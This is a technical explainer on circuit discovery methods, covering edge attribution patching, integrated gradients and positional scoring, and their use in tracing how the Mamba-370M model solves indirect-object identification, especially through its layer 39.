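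The choice of run matters most when contributions interact. Suppose two contributions, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Let $M = ab$ if the answer needs both, and $M = a + b - ab$ if either is enough. The table shows the score for $a$ in each case and the average over partial patches, which the next subsection explains.

| The answer needs | Gradient from clean run | Gradient from corrupted run | Average over partial patches |
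|---|---|---|---|
| both $a$ and $b$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| either $a$ or $b$ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The gradient from the clean run misses redundant contributions for the same reason that resample ablation does. The gradient from the corrupted run finds these but misses contributions that only work together. A circuit in which layer 0 prepares a name and a later layer moves it is likely to contain contributions that only work together, so using only the gradient from the corrupted run would be risky.

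### Averaging over partial patches

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso improve the approximation with integrated gradients, an existing attribution technique that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. They choose a number of steps, ITERS, and for each $k$ from 0 to ITERS − 1 set

$$\alpha_k = \frac{k}{\text{ITERS}-1}.$$

For each fraction $\alpha_k$, they then run a forward pass with every edge patched by that fraction and compute all the edge scores from its gradient. They average each edge's scores over the passes. With ITERS = 5, the fractions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the average includes both the clean run, where Syed and colleagues take their gradient, and the fully patched run. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso find that 5 to 10 steps are usually enough. Ten steps need ten forward and ten backward passes, far fewer than ACDC needs.

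Their formula for the partial patch appears to contain a misprint. It subtracts $\alpha_k$ times the *sum* of the clean and corrupted outputs:

$$\tilde{r}_t^{(j)} = r_t^{(j)} - \alpha_k\left(o_t^{(i)} + {o'}_t^{(i)}\right).$$

At $\alpha_k = 1$ this should reduce to their formula for an ordinary edge patch, but the corrupted output has the wrong sign. In the one-number example, it would give layer 2 an input of $7 - (2 + 5) = 0$ instead of 10. The version consistent with the ordinary patch is

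$$\tilde{r}_t^{(j)} = r_t^{(j)} - \alpha_k o_t^{(i)} + \alpha_k {o'}_t^{(i)}.$$

Phylliida's *ACDC* library, hosted on the same GitHub account as the Mamba study's code, also subtracts the uncorrupted output and adds the corrupted one. This supports the view that the sign printed in the paper is an error, although the library's example covers full patches, not partial ones.

Averaging gradients should help in Mamba because the step size acts through an exponential. In the earlier example with $A = -1$, raising the step size from 0.1 to 3 cuts the fraction of the hidden state kept from about 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 0.86. The gradient at 0.1 predicts a drop of 2.62, which is impossible for a fraction that started at 0.90. The gradient at 3 predicts a drop of 0.14. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced step sizes predicts a drop of 0.99, and averaging over ten predicts 0.91.

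However, using more steps doesn't make the score converge to the effect that ACDC measures. ACDC patches one edge while the rest of the current graph stays in place, whereas this version of integrated gradients moves all the edges together. When the answer needs both $a$ and $b$, corrupting $a$ alone lowers the metric by 1, but the averaged score is −0.5 for any number of steps because the method splits the total drop between the two contributions. Researchers often want this when ranking edges, since redundant edges also get some credit, but a score of −0.5 doesn't mean that patching the edge will lower the metric by 0.5.

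The intermediate passes also give the model inputs that no prompt would produce. Halfway along the path, the first layer receives the average of the embeddings for "Felix" and "Nora". Syed and colleagues suspected that weighted averages of embeddings are anomalous inputs and distort the metric between the two ends of the path. Integrated gradients are computed at those inputs, so some of the curvature they correct for may come from the blending.

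### Choosing how many edges to keep

EAP ranks the edges, but the researcher still has to decide how many to keep. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use binary search to find the smallest set of top-ranked edges that meets their 85% accuracy target. At each step, they keep the edges in the set, patch all the others, and measure accuracy. If accuracy reaches the target, they try a smaller set, and if not, a larger one. For 1,225 edges, the search takes at most 11 tests.

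Errors in the EAP scores can make the circuit larger than necessary. If EAP ranks an essential edge 400th, the search also has to keep the 399 edges above it. But because each test is a real ablation, these errors can't make a failing circuit look successful on the prompts used for the search.

For the same reason, the result is the smallest set for one ranking of the edges, and a different ranking might give a smaller set. Binary search also assumes that accuracy rises as edges are added, which may not be true if some edges hinder the task. If 50 edges give 86% accuracy and 60 give 84%, a search that tests 60 first will look for a larger set and never try 50.

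### One score per token

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso think the main drawback of automated methods is that these methods find important nodes without explaining what the nodes do. They see a partial exception in token-level scores, which they get by changing how they add up the EAP results. For instance, knowing that an edge matters at the second name is a clue to what it carries.

For each prompt, token and dimension of the residual stream, EAP multiplies the change in contribution by the gradient. In the ordinary version, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso sum these products over tokens and dimensions, then average over prompts. In positional EAP they sum over dimensions only, so every edge keeps one score for each token:

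$$s_t^{(i \to j)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts}}\left(\delta_t^{(i)} \cdot g_t^{(j)}\right).$$

On a 20-token prompt, scoring each edge separately at each token position gives 24,500 scores instead of 1,225, with no extra forward or backward passes. The binary search then needs at most 15 tests instead of 11.

Separate scores can reveal an edge that the summed score hides. Consider an edge with two tokens and a residual stream two numbers wide:

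| Position | Change in contribution | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$ |
| 2 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0.2)$ | $1 + 0 = +1$ |
| Sum | | | 0 |

The edge helps the task at position 1 and hinders it by the same amount at position 2. The summed score of 0 correctly estimates, to first order, the effect of patching both positions together. But ordinary EAP would rank this edge last and discard it, even though patching position 1 alone should lower the metric by 1. Only the positional scores show that the edge matters, and only a positional graph can keep it at position 1 while removing it at position 2.

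Many positional scores are necessarily zero. Mamba processes tokens from left to right, so the clean and corrupted runs are identical at every token before the first changed name. In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's example prompt, the fourth name is the fourteenth token, counting the start-of-text token. If a corruption changes only that name, the differences are zero at the first 13 tokens, and at most 8,575 of the 24,500 edges can have a nonzero score.

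Averaging over prompts can still hide or understate an edge's effect. An edge that scores −1 at some token on half the prompts and +1 on the other half averages to zero there, just as two positions can cancel within one prompt. If a batch mixes the five ways of corrupting a prompt, averaging also cuts the score of an edge that matters for only one of them to about a fifth.

Each token position must also have the same role in every prompt, or the average mixes unrelated computations. Only three of the four IOI templates in the Mamba study put the names at the same positions, so the study limited its position-by-position ablations to those three. In Phylliida's library, users must explicitly enable variable-length prompts, a safeguard against combining them with edges that depend on token position.

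### Edges between positions in transformers

Positional EAP for Mamba scores an edge at each token position but has no edges between positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for transformers that has both position-specific scores and edges between positions. Its graph has a separate node for every attention head, MLP and embedding at each token position, plus edges for the information that attention moves between positions.

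For an edge between nodes at the same position, they use the usual EAP formula. To score an attention edge from token $s$ to token $t$, they recompute the head's output at $t$ after corrupting one of three inputs: the value at $s$, the key at $s$, or the query at $t$, corrupted only where it is matched with the key at $s$. They then multiply the change in the head's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. The calculation inside the head is exact, including how a changed key shifts attention to or from other tokens, and the linear approximation applies only after the head.

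A researcher could score the hidden-state edges suggested earlier for Mamba in a similar way, by multiplying the change in token $s$'s contribution to the SSM's output at token $t$ by the gradient at that output. A 20-token prompt has 190 such token pairs per layer, or 9,120 across 48 layers. That is too many to patch one at a time, but they are easy to score with gradients.

Haklay and colleagues also measured how much ignoring position distorts EAP's ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges once by summing scores over positions within each prompt, which allows cancellation, and once by summing absolute values, which prevents it. The two rankings differed by 17.1% in the top 1% of edges and by 12.1% in the top 10%. When they applied one ranking method to different subsets of the data, the differences were only 3.9% and 2.3%, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the gap.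 The cancellation in the worked example above therefore also happens in a real model, though less severely.

Summing over positions can also favour the wrong edges even when no scores cancel. An edge with a small effect at every token can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. To measure this, Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. This problem also matters for Mamba's IOI circuit, since the relevant information arrives at five names and the model has to produce the answer only at the last token.

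The positional circuits were much smaller than ordinary ones at a given level of faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing a date range with a later year, positional circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Positional circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues report these gains as curves over circuit size, not as a single figure.

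Part of the improvement comes from how the circuits are defined. If the model needs an edge at one token of a 20-token prompt, an ordinary circuit has to include it at all 20, so a positional circuit with a twentieth of the edges may contain the same connections between components. Removing the extra copies is still useful, because they can carry information that interferes with the task, and researchers have to account for them to understand the circuit.

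To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "starting year", and score edges between spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another then count as the same position. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, define and apply the labels. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels, provided that Claude was also shown which tokens most influenced the model under study. The spans must occur in the same order in every prompt. The four IOI templates in the Mamba study meet this condition, so labelling the five names would let researchers average over all four.

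### How accurate the scores are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the effects of real patches in the small transformer that completes Python documentation. A straight-line fit between the two accounted for only about a quarter of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

They traced the largest errors by moving an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. In one case the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean end greatly exaggerated the total change. The other outliers they examined had similar curves, and all involved edges from the embedding. In IOI those edges carry the names into the model, so any Mamba circuit will depend on them. Averaging over partial patches should reduce this error, though the problem with blended embeddings still applies.

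Even so, EAP recovered circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand: IOI, the documentation task and the year task. EAP separated the edges of the manual circuit from the others better than ACDC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third. EAP had the best average over all three. Inaccurate estimates can still recover a circuit because the method only has to rank the important edges above the unimportant ones. Estimates that are twice too large don't change the ranking if the error is similar for every edge.

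On the IOI task, only six edges outside the manual circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25, so a large score was a good sign that an edge belonged. A small score was not good evidence for excluding an edge, because edges from the S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads had scores centred around zero even though these heads find the repeated name. EAP gave clearly one-sided scores only to edges from the name movers and negative name movers, which act directly on the output. A Mamba search could likewise underrate the layers that prepare information early on.

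The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues doesn't rely on manual circuits and instead measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Its faithfulness score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. A method has to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so it can't do well just by choosing a convenient cut-off. Mueller and colleagues then calculate two summary scores. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding the edges that help the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalizes any departure from the full model's behaviour, including doing the task better than the full model does.

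Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which include EAP, and methods that use optimization to learn which edges to mask. This is considerably stronger support for EAP than the original three tasks gave, but it comes from transformers. The distinction between the two summary scores also applies to the Mamba search. Its 85% accuracy target tests task performance, so a circuit can meet it without reproducing the full model's mistakes and opposing components.

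## Hand-run ablations of indirect-object identification in Mamba-370M

EAP only estimates the effect of a patch. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also patched mamba-370m by hand on IOI and measured the actual effects. Most of their results concern layer 39, the fortieth of the model's 48 layers. This layer appears to take in the names, hold them in its hidden state and write the answer to the residual stream at the last token.

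### The prompts

The four templates come from Conmy and colleagues, and the model is about 96% accurate on them. They open with "Then,", "Afterwards", "When" or "Friends", describe three people going somewhere, and end with two of the three giving something to the person the model has to name. A comma separates the two halves of the "When" template, and a full stop separates them in the others.

The table shows the five corruptions, with a letter for each name. The first three letters stand for the names in the first half of the prompt, and the last two stand for the names in the second half.

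| Name changed | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | C A B, A B | D A B, A B | C becomes D |
| second | A C B, A B | A D B, A B | C becomes D |
| third | A B C, A B | A B D, A B | C becomes D |
| fifth | A B C, A B | A B C, A C | C becomes B |
| fourth | A B C, A C | A B C, B C | B becomes A |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they replace every instance of one name, but the last two corruptions change only the mention in the second half. They changed one name at a time to keep the difference between the prompts small. They also required the answer to change, because otherwise a patch could work without visible effect.

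Each corruption changes a single token, at a different position in each case, so the study reports the five separately instead of averaging them.

### Corrupting one layer's input

In the first experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the input of one layer at one token position with its value from the corrupted run. They repeated this for every layer and position (960 patches per corruption on a 20-token prompt) and averaged each result over 80 examples. The normalized logit difference changed most when they patched layer 0 or layer 39.

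The patch changes only the copy of the residual stream that one layer reads, which is the same as patching every edge into that layer at one token. A similar example in the documentation for Phylliida's library overwrites the stream itself. Overwriting it at the changed name before layer 0 turns the clean run into the corrupted run, and doing so at a later layer still has a large effect if the model hasn't yet moved the name to another token. This locates the information, while patching one layer's copy shows whether that layer uses it. When layer 39 receives a corrupted name, all the other layers still receive the clean one directly, so a large effect means they can't make up for the error.

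Layer 0 is harder to interpret because its output goes to all 47 later layers. If it converts the raw embedding of a name into a form that later layers can use, corrupting its input would disrupt all of them, even if layer 0 never moved information between tokens. This experiment can't distinguish this conversion from moving a name to another position.

### Removing whole layers

In the second experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used zero ablation, setting one layer's contribution to zero so that the residual stream passed that layer unchanged. This method has no corrupted prompt and so no normalized logit difference. Instead, they converted the logits of four names, the three in the prompt and the one from the corruption, into probabilities that add up to 1. The intact model gives the right name a probability of 83%, where guessing would give 25%. Layers 0 and 39 were again the ones the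 model couldn't do without. The agreement is useful because zero ablation and resample ablation have different weaknesses.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then removed layers cumulatively, each time choosing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. They could remove about half of the 48 layers with little effect on accuracy, and GPT-2 small was similarly robust. One explanation is that all layers read and write information in the same format, so a later layer can still work when an earlier one is missing. They point out that the result also fits a model with several formats, for example one before layer 0, another between layers 0 and 39, and a third after layer 39.

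Half the layers are dispensable for IOI, but many of them probably do other work. *Mamba-Shedder* (2025), a study of model compression, also removed layers one after another, and measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks instead of IOI. Removing 7 of the 64 layers from the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, without retraining, lowered average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points to 57.7%. The same cut lowered the accuracy of a Mamba-2 model of similar size by 4.0 points.

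Layer 39, by contrast, may matter more for IOI than for language modelling as a whole. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed layers one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on a range of tasks. In their example, a 790-million-parameter Mamba, the most necessary layers were near the two ends of the network. Layer 0 of mamba-370m fits that pattern, but layer 39 fits less well because eight layers follow it. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ. Abbes and colleagues also found that layer 0 accounts for a smaller share of the total effect in Mamba models than in transformers.

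### Which layers have to move information between tokens

The third experiment was a search for the layers in which token cross-talk is necessary. To block it in a layer, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the input of the short convolution with its corrupted value at every position, which corrupts the SSM's input as well. If every layer has this patch, the last token receives no clean information about the earlier names. The search then goes as follows:

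1. Block cross-talk in all 48 layers.
2. Try unblocking each layer in turn, and keep the change that raises accuracy most.
3. Repeat until accuracy reaches about 0.9.

They ran the search separately for each combination of corruption and template. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set it found. Layer 39 was always the first addition and had a large effect, even though cross-talk was still blocked everywhere else at that point. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets. (Five corruptions and four templates make 20 combinations, and 18% of 20 isn't a whole number, so the search can't have produced exactly one set for each.)

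Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take this as strong evidence that layer 0 usually processes each name in place. In transformers, researchers suspect that the first layer joins up words that the tokenizer has split into several tokens. Mamba's layer 0 may do this too, but the experiment wouldn't detect it because every name in the prompts is a single token.

They warn that the method blocks only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so any cross-talk common to both continues. They also warn that unblocking one layer can change what another layer has to do. For example, if an early layer brings two names to the same token, a later layer can compare them there without any cross-talk of its own.

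The patch blocks more than communication between tokens. The current token reaches the SSM through the same convolution, so corrupting the convolution's input also corrupts much of the layer's processing of that token in place, leaving only the skip branch clean. A layer could therefore enter the set because the model needs this in-place processing, which weakens the evidence that layer 15 moves information between tokens. Layer 0's absence from most sets is more informative, because the model could do the task even with this extra corruption. It also suggests that layer 0's useful work goes through the skip branch, which the first experiment corrupted and this one didn't, though nobody has tested this.

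The sets may not be the smallest possible either, because a search that adds the best single layer at each step will miss two layers that help only as a pair. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that another behaviour in Mamba-2 can be localized in more than one way, so other sets may work equally well here.

### How layer 39 shifts names by one token

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next looked at what layer 39 keeps in its hidden state. Token $i$ writes $\bar{B}_i x_i$ into the state. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the state at each of the other tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high similarity many tokens later suggests that the state has retained what the token wrote.

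The tokens that stood out were one place after each name. In "Felix and Ruth", for instance, the trace of "Felix" would appear at "and". The details varied from name to name, and a similarity between vectors doesn't show that the model uses them, so the authors treat these plots only as a clue. There were two possible explanations for the shift:

- An earlier layer had already copied "Felix" into the residual stream at "and", and layer 39 read it there.
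- The stream at "and" didn't contain the name, and layer 39's own convolution fetched it from the token before.

These explanations predict different results from corrupting the convolution slices. At "and", the slice for the current token reads the stream at "and", while the slice for the previous token reads it at "Felix". Corrupting the current-token slice at "and" should damage the answer if an earlier layer did the copying, whereas corrupting the previous-token slice should damage it if layer 39 does the copying.

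Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched each slice of layer 39 separately at every position and found that the one that mattered was the previous-token slice, at the position one token after the name. Layer 39 itself therefore shifts the names by one token. Their later ACDC run gave the same result. The slice patching gives a more specific account of a mechanism than any other experiment on this model, because it compares two predictions about the same token and changes only one term of a sum.

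They patched only three slices, for the current token and the two before it, because the slice for three tokens back is always zero in this model. The missing slice probably makes little difference. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) tested different convolution widths in a simplified Mamba-2 and found that a width of two (the current token and the one before) gave most of the benefit.

The shift isn't specific to names, since the cosine plots show similar traces after other entities in the prompt. When a name has several tokens, the trace comes after the first one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the model does this. The behaviour is an example of off-by-one writing, Mamba's tendency to write a token's information into the hidden state at the following position. It may also be relevant to induction, where *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba's mechanism is similar to that of transformers,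 with slight differences.

Transformers vary in how much they depend on a comparable one-token shift for IOI. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that ablating the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, which was trained on the same dataset as mamba-370m, cut performance by 82 percentage points. Ablating such heads in an OLMo model of similar size raised it by 6 points. Because models that do the same task can differ this much, the result for mamba-370m can't be assumed to hold for other Mamba models.

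### Swapping one name for another

The next experiment tested whether editing the names inside layer 39 could change the model's answer. The researchers suspected that the layer represents names linearly, meaning that changing a name amounts to adding one fixed vector and subtracting another. They suspected this because a single layer changes its hidden state only by scaling it and adding to it.

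They ran the model on a large set of IOI prompts and recorded the input to layer 39's SSM one token after each name. For every name in each of the five positions, they averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors. They then tried two ways of writing a different name into a prompt. One replaces the SSM's input with the new name's average. The other subtracts the old name's average and adds the new one's. If "Felix" is at position $t$ and the new name is "Ivan", the edit is

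$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_{t+1} - \mu_{\text{Felix}} + \mu_{\text{Ivan}}.$$

The paper describes replacement as working adequately, while subtracting and adding gave the intended result more than 95% of the time. A likely reason is that replacement with an average discards everything particular to the prompt, whereas subtracting and adding changes only what depends on the name.

An edit succeeded if the new name's logit ended up higher than the old name's, even if the new name wasn't the model's top prediction. This is a fairly lenient test, but it still supports the convolution result. The edit doesn't change the SSM's input at the name's own token, so if the layer also relied on that input, the old name's logit should often have stayed higher.

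The evidence for linearity applies most directly to the SSM's input. A channel writes $\Delta_t (W_B \mathbf{x}_t)\, x_t$ into the hidden state, and all three factors depend on that input, so adding a vector to the input doesn't simply add a corresponding vector to the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SSM stores names linearly, but testing that properly would require making the same edit in the hidden state.

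#### Which positions are interchangeable

Because they had a separate average for each position, they could also use an average from one position at another. This worked among the first three names. For example, they could use the average for "Ivan" as the first name to write "Ivan" into the third position. The order of the names doesn't affect the right answer, so the layer may not record it. They also allow that the model may record the order and that another part of the circuit corrected the mismatch.

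The fourth and fifth names were much less compatible with the first three. These are the repeated names, which the model has to treat in the opposite way because a second mention rules a person out as the answer. It would make sense for layer 39 to receive them in a different form.

The convolution might create the different form by detecting the full stop between the two sentences. The table shows what the filter can read one token after each name in the "Then," template.

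| Name | Two tokens back | Previous token | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | , | name | , |
| second | , | name | and |
| third | and | name | went |
| fourth | . | name | and |
| fifth | and | name | gave |

Layer 39's convolution can reach the full stop for the fourth name but not for the fifth. Even if the slice for three tokens back had been working, it would have reached only as far as the fourth name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that the convolution can't distinguish the fifth name from the third. In principle it could, because the third is followed by "went" and the fifth by "gave". But the first three names are also followed by different tokens and are still interchangeable, so the following word probably doesn't explain the incompatibility.

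The difference must already be in the residual stream when it reaches layer 39. The embedding of "Nora" is the same at both mentions, and a layer that processes each token separately would treat them identically, so some layer before 39 has to bring information from elsewhere in the prompt to the second mention. The cross-talk search makes layer 0 an unlikely candidate in most cases and layer 15 a plausible one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave this part of the circuit to future work, so the hand-run experiments don't explain how the model recognizes a repeated name. In GPT-2 small, several classes of attention heads do this.

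### Where the answer leaves layer 39

A layer that stores the names in its hidden state could pass them on at any later token. To find out how long layer 39 stores them, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced its entire hidden state after one token with the state from the corrupted run, and repeated this for each token. The replacement first had an effect one token after the changed name, as expected from the convolution result, and continued to have one through the last token. The layer therefore keeps the relevant information until the end of the prompt.

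Layer 39 could still also write the information into the residual stream at earlier positions. To check, they left the hidden state alone and corrupted what layer 39 adds to the stream, again one position at a time. This made a difference only at the last position.

Patching one position at a time could still miss redundant copies at several earlier tokens, but a third test covers this possibility. The circuit they found with positional EAP included some edges leaving layer 39 at earlier tokens, all with very low scores. When they removed all these edges together, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%, and the normalized logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. They suggest that the edges are mostly spurious, or that other parts of the model take over once they are removed. Either way, the circuit does nearly as well when layer 39 can pass on clean information only at the last token.

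In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau found that late layers at the last token also matter when Mamba recalls facts. However, they patched the whole residual stream, which is bound to have a large effect at the last token near the end of the network because the model computes its prediction from it. The IOI result is more specific to one layer, since it concerns only what layer 39 adds to the stream. Eight more layers process the stream before the model predicts a name, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list how those layers decode the answer as an open question.

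## What the automated searches found on the same task

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also searched for mamba-370m's IOI circuit automatically. They ran EAP on the edges between layers, then ACDC on the remaining edges and the parts inside each layer. Separately, they ran positional EAP, which scores every edge at each token. The results match those of the manual ablations for layer 39. But the positional circuit also includes nearly all the other layers, even though removing about half of the model's layers has little effect on accuracy.

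### The runs without token positions

The first run used EAP with integrated gradients and the 85% accuracy target. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the resulting graph sparse, but they plot the surviving edges as a grid of dots without giving a count, so the claim is hard to judge against the full graph's 1,225 edges. Layers 39 and 15 stood out, as they had in the search for layers that must move information between tokens. The plots of edge scores and measured effects showed little until Ensign and Garriga-Alonso capped the values, probably because a few edges had much larger values than the rest.

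The circuit left after the ACDC pass had an average normalized logit difference of 0.84 and was 88% accurate on held-out prompts.

Accuracy rose above the 85% target because ACDC, with its very low threshold, deleted mostly edges that hinder the task. The size of the gain is uncertain because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report the EAP circuit's accuracy on the held-out prompts.

The ACDC circuit still gets 12% of prompts wrong, about three times the full model's error rate of 4%.

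ACDC found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts names by one token, as the manual patching had also found. This shows that the result doesn't depend on researchers choosing which layer and slices to examine. Both experiments patch the same model on the same kind of prompt, though, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

### Reading the positional graph

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list the positional circuit's edges for the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39, and show the rest in diagrams. The table gives the number of listed edges for a 20-token prompt. "Possible" means every edge of that type at the five name tokens.

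| Edges | Kept at names | Possible at names | Kept at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding → any layer | 165 | 240 | 0 |
| layer 0 → later layers | 159 | 235 | 0 |
| layers 0–38 → layer 39 | 184 | 195 | 11 |
| layer 39 → later layers and output | 3 | 45 | 15 |

Five edges from layer 0 to layer 39 appear in two rows, so the lists contain about 530 different edges, or 2% of the 24,500 in the full positional graph. This is a lower bound on the circuit's size because the count leaves out edges that appear only in diagrams.

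The embedding and layer 0 supply the names to most layers up to layer 40, and to none after it. Almost every layer before 39 then sends information to layer 39 at each of the five name positions. Layer 39 feeds the last few layers and the output.

The embedding has no edges at tokens other than names because the clean and corrupted prompts differ only at names. Layer 0 has no edges at those tokens either, though it probably would if it moved names to later tokens. This supports the conclusion from the hand-run experiments that layer 0 mostly processes names in place.

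#### Why so many layers are in the circuit

Every layer from 0 to 38 has at least one edge to layer 39, which has at least one edge to each of layers 40, 41 and 43 to 47. The circuit therefore includes at least 47 of the 48 layers, and layer 42 is the only one not listed. It is sparse mainly in its token positions.

The two kinds of ablation may explain the difference from the layer-removal experiment. Removing a layer only deletes its contribution, whereas excluding an edge replaces the contribution with a corrupted one, which may carry the wrong name. If dozens of layers each add a little information about a name, excluding many of their edges would give layer 39 a mixture of the right and wrong names. Some edges may be in the circuit only because their corrupted versions hurt performance. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't test this.

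The circuit also contains edges that have no effect. At the first name, layer 28 has an edge to layer 39 but no incoming edges. Every token before that name is the same in both prompts, so once all of layer 28's inputs at the name are corrupted, its output there is exactly its corrupted output. Keeping the outgoing edge is then the same as patching it. Edges from layers 1, 5, 32 and 34 to layer 39 have the same problem at this token. Removing all five would give a smaller circuit with the same accuracy. An ACDC pass would have deleted them, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran ACDC only on the graph without positions.

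### Following one name through the middle layers

The least understood part of the graph lies between layers 28 and 35. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe layers 28, 31 to 34 and 40 as part of a complex circuit. They hide the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39 to make their diagram readable, and in a second version they also hide layer 35.

Take the prompt "Then, Nora, Felix and Ruth went to the museum. Ruth and Nora gave a ring to", where the answer is Felix. The second "Ruth" is the fourth name, and it rules Ruth out. The listed edges at this token form the following path:

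1. Layers 28 and 30 receive the name from the embedding and from layer 0.
2. Layer 32 receives nothing about it from the embedding or layer 0. Its input comes from layers 28 and 30.
3. Layer 34 receives the name from layer 32 and has no outgoing edge at this token.

The path appears to continue at the next token, "and", where layers 31, 32 and 34 each have an edge to layer 39. None of them has one at "Ruth" itself. The word "and" is the same in both prompts, so anything useful at that position must have come from an earlier token. The simplest explanation is that these layers shift the name forward by one token, as layer 39 does. Layer 34 also has no edge to layer 39 at "Felix" but has one at the "and" that follows.

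This is only a plausible reading, because the graph has no edges between tokens and the information at "and" could have come from an earlier name. Even if it is right, the route is probably minor, since manual patching showed that layer 39 gets the names mainly through its own previous-token slice.

Seven layers (28, 29, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 38) also have edges to layer 39 at the last token, "to". These layers must either receive name information that has already reached the last token or bring it there themselves. Layer 39 uses its input at the current token to compute $C_t$, which determines what it reads from its hidden state. The seven edges could therefore influence which name layer 39 retrieves, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small alter the name movers' queries. This is one of the more promising leads in the graph, but nobody has tested it. Patching the seven edges would show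 whether $C_t$ changes in a way that favours a repeated name.

### Layer 39's outgoing edges

Layer 39 has 18 outgoing edges in the positional circuit. Five are at the last token and go to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and to the output. Seven are at "gave", the token after the fifth name. The other six are at the first three names, the full stop, the "and" between the fourth and fifth names, and the object ("ring" in the example). Layer 39 acts mainly at the last token judging by the size of the scores, but most of its edges are at earlier tokens.

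These 13 are the edges that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed together in the hand-run analysis, with little loss of performance. Their two explanations, spurious edges and backup behaviour, could apply to different edges. The three at the first three names can't carry the answer, because the model hasn't yet seen which names recur. The seven at "gave" are better candidates for a real but redundant route. Layer 39 writes each name into its hidden state one token late, so "gave" is the first token at which its state can contain all five names. In principle, layer 39 could output the answer there, and a later layer could carry it to the last token.

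Such a route would have to be partial, since corrupting layer 39's output at just the last token damages the answer. A researcher could look for backup behaviour by removing the 13 edges and measuring whether other layers contribute more to the right name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report that measurement.

### How complete the account is

The automated searches were most useful for finding connections that nobody had thought to test by hand, such as the edges into layer 39 at the last token and the path through layers 28 to 34. They were less useful for explaining what the connections do. For example, hand-run and automated searches both pick out layer 15, and its edges to layer 39 are all at names. That fits the idea that layer 15 helps the model recognize a repeated name, but nobody has examined its activations in detail.

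*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides manual circuit discovery into five steps: choosing a behaviour, defining the graph, locating the important nodes and edges, interpreting each component, and evaluating the circuit. The Mamba study covers four of these steps reasonably well, but it interprets only layer 39, and only in part. The table compares the Mamba study's positional circuit with the one Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small.

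| | GPT-2 small | mamba-370m |
|---|---|---|
| Size of circuit | 26 of 144 attention heads | at least 47 of 48 layers |
| Score of circuit alone | 87% of the full logit difference | normalized logit difference of 0.877 |
| Ablation outside the circuit | average activations | activations from the corrupted prompt |
| Components with a known role | all 26 heads, in seven classes | layer 39, in part |
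| Detection of the repeated name | several classes of heads | unknown |

The scores look similar but aren't directly comparable because the ablations and prompts differ. The sizes aren't quite comparable either, since a Mamba layer does far more than one attention head and Wang and colleagues ablated only heads. The last two rows show the larger gap, which the automated searches narrowed only slightly.

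*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a complete circuit as one that captures every pathway the model uses for the task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not report testing for completeness.

They also searched only on prompts with three names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests how much this might matter in a transformer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit that EAP with integrated gradients found on two-name prompts scored 0.94 on those prompts but 0.77 on three-name ones. A circuit found on three-name prompts scored 0.95 on two-name ones. If Mamba behaves similarly, its circuit may also work on two-name prompts, but nobody has checked.

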